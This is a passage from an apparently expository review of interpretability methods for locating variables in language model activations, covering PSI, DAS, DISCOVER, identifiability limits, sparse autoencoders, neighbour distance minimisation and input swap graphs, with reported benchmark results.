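The table gives IIA at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B for five variables from the MIB benchmark. PSI used subspaces of the same size as those used for the published DAS results.

| Variable | PSI | DAS | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice: position | 92% | 93% | 33% |
| Simple multiple choice: letter | 99% | 97% | 28% |
| Science questions: position | 89% | 88% | 33% |
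| Science questions: letter | 98% | 94% | 27% |
| Addition: carry | 46% | 35% | 26% |

Across these tasks and three models, PSI matched or beat the published DAS score in ten of twelve comparisons and trailed by about a point in the other two. But the published DAS runs used less data and training. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same number of training examples and updates on one of these variables (the position in simple multiple choice), PSI scored 90.2% and DAS 91.7%.

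They also tested how much the matched pairs contributed. With targets read from the model, shuffling which source went with which base left IIA at 89.9%. Using only the base prompts as sources lowered it to 84.2%, so the variety of sources mattered more than the matching.

PSI did worse than DAS on all six RAVEL comparisons. Its library for RAVEL contained every country, continent and language, and the model spread its probability over many of them. For the continent variable, the most probable entry was correct on only 43.8% of prompts.

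The MIB experiments used correct answers to remove training prompts that the model got wrong. This filter proved unnecessary, since the score for position in Gemma 2 2B fell only from 90.2% to 89.3% without it.

#### Science questions without correct answers

A high-level model of answering science questions is hard to write because the task takes knowledge that no short algorithm provides. Muratore and Mathis trained PSI, without using the correct answers, on 2,241 four-choice science questions, of which Gemma 2 2B answered 79.7% correctly. They then swapped subspaces between new questions and checked whether the model chose the same answer position as it had for the source question.

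| Training target | All 589 pairs | 111 pairs where the model got the source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's full reading (PSI) | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Model's top answer | 92.9% | 79.3% |
| Correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% |

PSI's advantage is largest on inputs the model gets wrong. A swap transfers what the model has computed, including its mistakes, so the correct answer should not be the target in those cases. On MIB's score, however, which is based on correct answers, the subspace trained on correct answers did slightly better than PSI (71.5% against 70.0%).

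#### Requesting an answer

Because the library fixes the possible answers in advance, a researcher can also request one without a source prompt. Muratore and Mathis trained a small linear map, together with the subspace, to turn the difference between the requested and current readings into a change within the subspace. The model gave 94.8% of the requested answers on new multiple-choice prompts (coincidentally the same figure as in the science experiment) and 63.7% on the addition task, where chance was 50%.

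This success is weak evidence about location. In the multiple-choice task, the same kind of map also produced 83.9% of the requested answers when it was restricted to the directions of greatest variation, which are chosen without regard to the output. It produced only 34.2% when it was restricted to a random subspace.

#### The alternatives still need names

With PSI, the researcher doesn't have to supply the correct answers or the algorithm, but still has to list the alternatives and know that they belong to one variable. This is easy for four option labels. For the carry in 47 + 28, the library is 75 (with the carry) and 65 (without it), and writing it requires knowing what a carry does. For the two uses of "and", the library might be a full stop and "the", but a researcher would choose those only after noticing how the sentences differ. PSI therefore needs less information than DAS to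 test a distinction, but the researcher still has to propose the distinction.

### Assuming a structure instead of labelling swaps

DISCOVER uses no swaps in training. It assumes that activations represent *fillers*, such as words, in *roles*, such as subject and object. A representation that only added up word vectors could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". DISCOVER therefore gives each filler a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$, and approximates the activation as

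$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The tensor product $f_i \otimes r_i$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so "cats" as subject has a different representation from "cats" as object. The researcher specifies the role of each word, and training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the vectors to bring $E$ as close as possible to the activations.

McCoy and colleagues applied this to GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the input with the values from this equation. With the best set of roles for each task, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

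#### Editing one part of the structure

The equation also predicts how to change one part of a representation. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" as an object adjective and added the one for "polite" as a subject adjective. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way succeeded 98% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, including changing numbers in arithmetic and moving letters between lists in code, the average success rate was 90.3%.

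These edits took their new values from the fitted equation, not from another input, so they are not interchange interventions. They also changed every position that should contain information about the moved word, so they don't locate the structure at a single word. Editing only that word's own position worked almost as well for replacing a filler, but much less well for changing a role.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model combines roles and fillers systematically or stores each pair as a separate item. They left some pairs out of DISCOVER's training, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the model stored each pair separately, nothing in the training data would show how to represent the missing ones, and DISCOVER could place $n$ such fillers correctly only by chance, with a success rate of at most $1/n!$. It did substantially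 better than this for almost every model and task, but not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

McCoy and colleagues call this version of DISCOVER supervised because a person must propose the roles. Good results also don't show that only one set of roles fits. If a network encoded position only from the left, roles based on position from both ends would fit equally well, since they contain the same information and more. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned the roles itself but still assumed that there were roles and fillers.

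### Why data alone do not fix the answer

Without labels, several answers may fit even unlimited data equally well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a dataset. Suppose two or more independent factors $z$ generate the data. There are then infinitely many reversible functions $f$ that mix all the factors but give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$. The mixed factors could have produced the same data, so no method can identify the real set from the data alone.

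#### A rotation that leaves the distribution unchanged

Suppose a site has two coordinates: $z_1$ measures how animate a noun is, and $z_2$ how formal it is. If they are independent and each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}.$$

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so the activations form a round cloud with no preferred axes. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

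$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the new coordinates have the same density as the old ones and are also independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) generalizes this argument to any number of Gaussian factors.

The choice of axes does matter for a swap. Take a base at $(z_1, z_2) = (-1, 1)$ and a source at $(1, 1)$, which differ in animacy but are equally formal. Swapping $z_1$ gives $(1, 1)$, as intended. Swapping $u_1$ instead raises $u_1$ from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$ and gives $(0, 2)$. This moves animacy only halfway and makes the noun more formal than either input.

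The same problem arises with non-Gaussian factors if the mixing can be non-linear. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes how to reduce these cases to the Gaussian one by reshaping each factor separately until it is Gaussian, then rotating the factors together. Reversing the reshaping restores the original distributions but leaves the factors mixed.

A low reconstruction error doesn't single out one set of features either. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that the reconstruction is unchanged if one half of an autoencoder mixes its features and the other half undoes the mixing. Penalties, such as those that encourage sparsity, favour some solutions, but several sparse solutions may still score about equally well.

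Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate factors such as shape and position. The random starting point and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They report in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that settings that had worked on another dataset beat randomly chosen ones only 59.3% of the time. An unsupervised method can therefore still depend on labels if someone uses them to choose which of its results to keep.

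#### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Several extra assumptions can rule out the alternatives:

- *Non-Gaussian factors and linear mixing.* Independent factors are then unique up to order and scale, provided that at most one is Gaussian, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains. Mixing independent factors generally makes them look more Gaussian, so independent component analysis searches for the least Gaussian directions.
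- *Unequal variances.* If the true directions are at right angles and their variances all differ, the cloud is stretched and its axes can be found even for Gaussian factors. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes this case.
- *Time or context.* Hyvärinen and colleagues review results for non-linear mixing that use the order of the data or an observed variable that changes the factors' distributions. For text, the genre of a document might be such a variable.
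- *Sparse influence.* *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* obtains a unique answer by assuming a sparse pattern in how the factors affect the measurements.
- *Pairs or interventions.* Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs in which unknown concepts change, and can recover those concepts up to order and scale. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that data from interventions can also make the answer unique.

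These assumptions may not hold for language. Joshi and colleagues give the example of paired texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A shift autoencoder would learn a mixture of the two, and more pairs of the same kind would not separate them.

A unique set of features may also not allow separate control of each concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Most features tracked only one of these concepts, but changing the best feature for one concept often affected others too.

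Interpretability papers seldom list such assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The sample was small and not random, but it included the study that applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca.

The impossibility proof concerns methods that only observe data, but a researcher can also intervene on a network by swapping activations. Swaps show what an activation does as well as how often it occurs, and a computer can run millions of them without human labels. In the rotation example, swapping $u_1$ would have side effects on formality that swapping $z_1$ would not. But the known results typically require interventions on the underlying factors, and someone who hasn't yet found the factors can't be sure of changing just one.

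### Criteria for a discovery method

A method that discovers a semantic distinction should do three things without labels for that distinction:

1. It should propose a region that carries the distinction.
2. It should group inputs by their values in that region, including inputs it has not seen before, so that a person can read the groups and try to name the difference.
3. Swaps in the region should have the predicted effects on new inputs.

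Researchers can use the groups to predict what each swap should do. Copying the region from another member of the same group should leave the output roughly unchanged, while copying it from a different group should move the output towards what the model predicts for that group. This follows the logic of PSI, but uses groups found by the method instead of a list written by a person. Researchers can compare the results with those from swapping random subspaces of the same size and from using randomly formed groups.

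Meeting only some of these criteria is not enough. Clustering activations produces groups, but they may have no effect on the output. DAS finds regions that pass swap tests, but only for distinctions someone has labelled. The corpus search that suggested two uses of "and" came close to meeting them all, but it used a direction derived from sentences already sorted by acceptability, and the researchers did not run swaps on the passages they found.

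A region that encodes only the word the model is about to output could also meet all three criteria. To rule this out, the new inputs should include contexts in which the same distinction requires different words. For example, intervening on a region for animacy should change the output from "storm" to "engineer" after "by the", but from "which" to "who" after a noun.

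## Finding subspaces from the shape of the activations

A language model's activations don't fill their space evenly. If a site carries a distinction, inputs on opposite sides of it should produce activations that differ in some regular way. A method might detect that regularity without anyone specifying what it means. Sparse autoencoders look for directions that are each active on only a few inputs, and neighbour distance minimisation looks for subspaces that vary independently. Neither method uses the model's output during training, so the directions and subspaces they find may have no effect on it. Researchers therefore test them afterwards with swaps.

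### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. Suppose an activation has two units and the network uses three directions, 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves the right feature. If the first two features are active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative number to zero again leaves the right features, but at half their true strength. Researchers call this overlapping storage *superposition*.

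A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features. Its encoder computes a value $z_j$ for each feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions $d_j$ in those amounts:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

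The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second favours solutions in which most features are inactive. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest feature values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's activations, each of which is a list of 2,304 numbers. The SAEs had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

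To swap features, the experimenter encodes the base and source activations, copies the values of some features from source to base, and decodes the result. Copying the right features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. However, training the SAE does not identify which features represent the country. Experiments on RAVEL use the expected output of each swap to learn which features to copy, so selecting the features requires labelled data even though the SAE is trained without it.

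### Grammatical features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used SAEs to study whether models use the same features for number, gender, tense and other categories across 23 languages. They trained one SAE on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, a mostly English model, and another on the middle layer of Aya 23 8B, a model built for those languages. They trained both SAEs on mostly English text.

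The researchers used labels to find the relevant features. For each category and language, they trained a probe on labelled sentences and used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output. They then compared the 32 most influential features across languages. For some categories, up to half were shared. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

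Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore relied mainly on a small set of shared features, but this doesn't show that the model relies on them too.

To test how features affect the model's own output, the researchers set one feature to a multiple of its highest normal value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other categories. For some categories, though, changing one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the values for each language and category, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little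 effect on what the model wrote.

These were not interchange interventions, because the new values did not come from another sentence. The results still complement the finding that DAS directions transfer between languages, because Brinkmann and colleagues' SAEs learned their features without grammatical labels.

### Comparisons with neurons and DAS

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of dividing up an activation before a swap. They used the expected outputs to learn which neurons (the activation's individual units), principal components or features from publicly available SAEs to copy. They also used those outputs to learn the directions for DAS. The table shows the methods' RAVEL scores at the best layer, as percentages.

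| What the swap copies | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

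SAE features were no better than neurons overall, and they did worse on the position of the correct answer in simple multiple-choice questions. For this variable in Gemma 2 2B, DAS scored 93% and neurons 84%. SAE features scored 65%, lower than copying the whole activation (77%). SAE features scored higher than DAS for the carried digit in Gemma (44% against 35%), but the researchers regard all of Gemma's scores on that task as chance.

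A researcher who already has labels therefore has little reason to start from an SAE. But the benchmark tests only variables that someone has named, so it doesn't measure how useful SAE features are for suggesting new variables.

### Features that don't depend on what the model learned

Researchers usually name an SAE feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Korznikov and colleagues automated this with two copies of GPT-4o mini. One was given up to 15 such passages and wrote a short description of the feature. The other used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature, half of which did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

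SAE features can score well even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replies in part that the features from random networks tend to be simple, such as a feature that responds to a single token. This makes sense, because even a random network gives related activations to different occurrences of the same word. An untrained network might therefore have a feature for "storm", but it is much less likely to have one for inanimate nouns in general, because random weights don't group words by meaning. Repeating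 a search on an untrained copy of the model would test whether a proposed semantic feature depends on learning.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move as long as its cosine with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. On RAVEL, where a perfect score is 1, the unrestricted SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, the version with fixed directions 0.57 to 0.62, and the version with limited movement up to 0.78.

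The SAEs with the last score could still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can also reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start. The score for fixed random directions is more worrying, since supervised selection from more than 70,000 of them can apparently find a combination that often changes the right attribute. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

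They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without having a feature for a rare distinction.

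#### Different features from different runs

Korznikov and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs are sensitive to their random starting point, including Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. We might expect this because more than one set of features may fit the same unlabelled data. One run could produce a feature for people in general, and another could produce separate features for occupations and first names. A researcher who relies on a single run may therefore mistake an accident of training for one of the model's categories. Checking whether a feature recurs in several runs would reduce this risk, though features can also recur for reasons unrelated to the model's computation.

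#### Side effects on other concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues measured the size of the side effects of changing a feature for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain). They also found that each concept was spread over several features, since a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance in predicting a concept.

They measured side effects by setting the best feature for each value of a concept, such as "past", to five times its maximum and using probes on the last layer to measure the changes. They defined *selectivity* as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. Standard SAEs averaged 0.25 to 0.31. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is about half the size of the intended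 one. SAEs that keep only the largest feature values were more selective, averaging 0.45 to 0.84.

When the researchers changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other in the usual sense. But each feature affected several concepts by itself. One possible reason is that the features that best detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. The large changes may also have exaggerated the side effects, because five times the maximum is far outside the normal range.

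*Superposition Without Interference?* proposes making the features' directions closer to perpendicular. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf added a penalty for overlapping directions to an SAE's training, then placed the SAE inside Gemma 2 2B and trained the model to work with it. Accuracy on mathematical word problems did not change significantly. In one problem about a boy named Mike, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624.

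The authors report that stronger penalties made such changes more isolated. But swapping names in maths problems is an easier test than separating tense from voice, and the procedure alters the model. It might help build models that are easier to control, but it doesn't show where an existing model represents a meaning. *From Isolation to Entanglement* also found that features with separate, additive effects still changed the wrong concepts, which is another reason for caution.

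### A feature may mark only one value

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, point out that an SAE feature often corresponds to one value of a variable. Suppose one feature is active when the previous word is "John" and another when it is "Mary", and that the base has "John" and the source has "Mary". Copying only the "Mary" feature from the source makes the activation indicate both names. Copying only the "John" feature, which is inactive in the source, leaves it indicating neither. Swapping the names requires copying both features, and copying these two would not swap other names.

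The variable here is the previous word, which involves a separate feature for every possible word. An SAE doesn't show which features belong together. For a semantic distinction such as animacy, it might provide features for doctors, children and storms without showing that the model treats doctors and children alike. Huang and Hahn's method looks for a subspace that holds the whole group of features.

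### Neighbour distance minimisation

Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), assumes that a network's features fall into groups. Features in the same group are mutually exclusive, like the possible previous words, while features from different groups vary independently. Mutually exclusive features can share a few dimensions without much confusion, as in the example with three directions in a plane, because at most one is active at a time. Features from different groups are often active together, so keeping those groups at right angles reduces confusion between them.

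Huang and Hahn first checked this in a small network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. After training, the directions of features within a group overlapped, but the two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces. The separation weakened when both groups were inactive most of the time and their features rarely occurred together.

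#### A picture in three dimensions

Suppose activations have three coordinates. Three mutually exclusive features point in different directions in the horizontal plane, and two more point up and down. Every activation is the sum of one horizontal feature and one vertical feature, each with varying strength. The activations therefore lie on three vertical sheets, one along each horizontal direction.

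If we split the space correctly, into the floor and the vertical, the points' positions on the floor fall along three lines, where they are crowded and each has a close neighbour. If we instead pair the vertical with one of the floor's axes, the points spread over a whole wall, and their nearest neighbours are much further away. For example, if 10,000 points are scattered at random along a line of length 1, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.00005. In a square with sides of length 1, it is about 0.005. NDM searches for the split that makes these distances small.

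#### The procedure

Like DAS, NDM learns an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the activations, but it needs no pairs, labels or outputs:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and collect activations $h_1, \ldots, h_N$ at one site.
2. Rotate each activation to get $\hat{h}_n = R h_n$, and cut its coordinates into $S$ equal blocks. In GPT-2 Small, the 768 coordinates start as 24 blocks of 32.
3. For each activation and each block, find the other activation whose coordinates in that block are closest.
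4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
5. At regular intervals, merge blocks that are still strongly related, then continue from step 3.
6. Stop when no two blocks are related strongly enough to merge.

The loss in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert \hat{h}_n^{(s)} - \hat{h}_{n^*}^{(s)} \big\rVert,$$

where $\hat{h}_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation in block $s$ and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block.

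Step 5 uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the coordinates in one block reduces uncertainty about those in another. Huang and Hahn divide it by the two blocks' total number of dimensions and merge the blocks if the result is above a threshold, which is 0.04 in their best setting for GPT-2. Merging corrects for starting blocks that are too small to hold a whole group.

The method also has a justification that doesn't depend on exact groups. The total dependence among the blocks is

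$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \ldots, X_S),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a variable is. Rotating the activations doesn't change the last term. Shorter distances to neighbours generally mean lower entropy within the blocks, so reducing them makes the blocks more independent. This works only if the activations have a shape to exploit. With a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation gives the same distances and NDM has no basis for choosing one.

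### Tests in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on information that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small. Four of their five tests used the task with two names, in which the model completes "John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. These tests concerned the previous word, the position of the repeated name (at two layers) and the repeated name itself. The fifth concerned the starting year in prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a number above 32.

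The researchers swapped one subspace at a time and measured how much each swap changed the output. If a single subspace carries the information, only one swap should have much effect. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If $\Delta_s$ is the effect of swapping subspace $s$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{s} \sum_{t} |\Delta_s - \Delta_t|}{2S \sum_s \Delta_s}.$$

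With four subspaces, effects of 5, 5, 5 and 5 give 0, and effects of 20, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75. The maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of subspaces grows. Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as good.

A partition could do well on this measure just by putting everything in one huge subspace, so the researchers also calculated $G$ after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. The table shows averages over the five tests.

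| Partition | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better ordering) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

To get subspaces from an SAE, the researchers clustered features with similar directions. These clusters concentrated the effects about as well as NDM did before the adjustment for size. But NDM's effective subspaces were smaller, which is an advantage for locating a variable precisely.

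The result was clearest for the previous word, where swapping one subspace changed the difference between the two names' logits by 3.60 and no other swap changed it by more than 0.03. For the starting year, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and no other swap lowered it by more than 5.4. The effects were less concentrated for the repeated name, with an unadjusted $G$ of only 0.50.

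The overall score of 0.71 is the highest among 24 settings, which the researchers compared on these same tests. Training used no labels, but choosing the setting relied on what was already known about GPT-2. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and 22 settings beat the best result for SAE clusters, so this advantage doesn't depend on picking the best setting. The best setting's score fell to 0.61 when the activations came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

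NDM's subspaces are also less likely than those found by DAS to combine a direction that has no effect with one that is normally inactive. NDM never uses the model's output, so it is not rewarded for finding such combinations. Huang and Hahn add that cutting the space along a combined direction would leave two parts with high mutual information, which NDM is designed to avoid.

### Context and stored knowledge in larger models

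The researchers then applied NDM to Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. Nobody had traced detailed circuits in these models, so they designed prompts in which two sources of information conflict. One prompt begins with the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later has the model complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from its training.

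The source prompts used made-up names to disable either recall or copying. Replacing both mentions of Planck left the model with no stored knowledge about the person, though it could still copy the answer. Replacing only the first mention left the second without a match, which should prevent copying but not recall. The researchers swapped each subspace at every word position, using 552 prizewinners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma.

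Without a swap, Qwen gave the context's answer about 60% of the time. This rose to 100% when the researchers swapped in one 256-dimensional subspace from prompts with both names replaced. Swapping in the same subspace from prompts with only the first name replaced made no difference. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected either copying or recall. With random rotations and principal components, subspaces that affected one tended to affect the other too.

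This is good evidence that NDM separates parts of the activation with different functions, but weaker evidence about what those parts contain. For instance, a subspace needed for copying might hold the fact that a name is repeated rather than the answer to be copied. Huang and Hahn therefore claim only that the subspaces mediate the two routes.

### Giving a region a meaning by reading its inputs

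NDM returns sets of directions without names. To interpret one, Huang and Hahn look for inputs that produce similar activations within it:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text, keep the activation at every word, and record its part in each subspace. For GPT-2 Small, they collected about 1.2 million activations per site.
2. Choose one word in one passage as a query.
3. Find other words whose activations point in a similar direction within the subspace, usually with a cosine of at least 0.85.
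4. Read these words in context and look for what they share with the query.
5. Repeat with other queries in the same subspace.

For example, one query was the word "a" in a passage about licences, where it came after "under". At layer 4, four subspaces each gave a different set of matches. In one, the matches were all occurrences of "a". In another, they were words that came after "under". In a third, they were words at about the same position, around the 118th token. In the fourth, they came from passages about licences and permission.

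Comparing several queries shows what kind of information the subspace holds. One query suggests only that the second subspace represents "the previous word is 'under'". When the query was the next word, "different", the matches all followed "a". Together, the queries suggest that the subspace represents the previous word, whatever it is. This is an advantage over reading SAE features, where a researcher would have to find the feature for each previous word and notice that these features belong together.

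At layer 4, the researchers interpreted nine of the 11 subspaces in this way. Five held slightly different information about the most recent words, and the other four held information about the previous word, repetition, position and topic. At layer 9, one of the 13 subspaces seemed to track grammatical role, such as whether a word was the subject or began a clause, and four had no clear interpretation.

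These readings depend on the judgement of the researchers, who sometimes lowered the cosine threshold to 0.7 to get enough examples. Some subspaces also had different meanings on different inputs. The repetition subspace, for example, responded to rare words that had occurred before, but otherwise held the current word. Korznikov and colleagues' automated test could be adapted to check the readings, with one reader describing what a subspace holds and another using the description to predict which new inputs will match. A description that fits the matches still may not explain the subspace's effect on the output. Swaps between inputs that differ only in the proposed meaning would test whether it does.

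### Why semantic distinctions may stay hidden

Huang and Hahn come closest to finding a distinction of meaning with their subspaces for topic and grammatical role. Two properties of their method make finer distinctions hard to find.

The first is the size of NDM's blocks, which start at 32 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, 64 in Qwen and 72 in Gemma, and only grow with merging. A two-way distinction such as animacy may need only one dimension, so other information would probably fill most of its block. Inputs with similar activations in the block would then share that other information, and someone reading them might never notice the distinction. Huang and Hahn expect that variables with few values, such as sentiment, occupy very small subspaces that the current method doesn't isolate. They started with two-dimensional blocks in the artificial network but didn't test blocks that small in language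 models.

The second is independence. NDM merges subspaces that carry a lot of information about each other, and meanings are often related in this way. For example, a city's country determines its continent, which is partly why Huang and Hahn avoided using RAVEL's attributes as separate targets. The problem is worse for distinctions between words. If a noun is "engineer", it is animate, so animacy can't be independent of the word itself. NDM may leave animacy inside a subspace for the current word even if the model later uses animacy separately.

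Dividing the subspaces further might help with both problems. Huang and Hahn suggest a hierarchy in which the first division separates nearly independent information and later ones separate related information within each part. They tried a version that repeatedly splits subspaces, but in preliminary tests it took longer and did no better than merging. They also discuss training an SAE inside each subspace with only one feature active at a time, so that each feature should correspond to a cluster of activations. These clusters would provide the explicit groups of inputs that NDM lacks, and researchers could test whether swaps between those groups change the output as expected.

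## Finding categories from the pattern of successful swaps

With sparse autoencoders and neighbour distance minimisation, researchers first look for structure in the activations, then test the results with swaps. Researchers can also start with the swaps. If copying a component's activation from one sentence into another leaves the model's output unchanged, the later layers probably treat the component's two activations alike. Running this swap for every pair of sentences gives a table of successes and failures. Sets of sentences that can all exchange activations successfully suggest categories, which a person can try to name by reading the sentences.

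### A small example

Take six sentences that begin "I know what she" and continue with verb phrases from Boguraev and Mahowald's study of "and". The site is the activation at "and" after layer 6 of GPT-2. A swap succeeds if it changes the probability of a full stop after the last verb by less than five percentage points. In this invented table, each row is a base and each column is a source:

| Base | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
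|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. looked down and saw | – | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. went home and got | yes | – | yes | no | no | no |
| 3. ran out and got | yes | yes | – | no | no | no |
| 4. cooked dinner and read | no | no | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 5. baked cookies and won | no | no | no | yes | – | yes |
| 6. drank whiskey and played | no | no | no | no | yes | – |

We can turn the table into a graph by drawing each sentence as a point and joining two points with a line, called an edge, if the swap succeeds in both directions. The edges are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. Swapping activations from sentence 3 or 6 into sentence 4 also succeeds, but the reverse swaps fail, so these pairs have no edge. The graph has two groups, sentences 1 to 3 and sentences 4 to 6, with no edge between them.

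Someone reading the groups might propose that "and" has two uses, or that the grouping depends on whether the first verb has a direct object. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show a difference between the sentences.

The researcher chose the site, the sentences and the test of success in advance, but not the categories or their number. Those three choices still matter a great deal. Six sentences picked from both ends of a list of acceptability ratings are likely to form two groups, and only someone who already knew something about the sentences would have thought to measure full stops.

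### Input swap graphs

Variengien (2023), in *Input swap graphs*, a post about work done at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied this idea to the task with two names, where the model completes "John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. He swapped the output of one attention head at a time and compared the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after the swap, using the KL divergence. A Gaussian kernel turned each divergence $d$ into an edge weight. In its usual form, this is

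$$w = e^{-d^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

which is near 1 if the swap changes almost nothing and near 0 if it changes a lot. He set $\sigma$ so that a quarter of the divergences were smaller than it. There is therefore no sharp line between success and failure.

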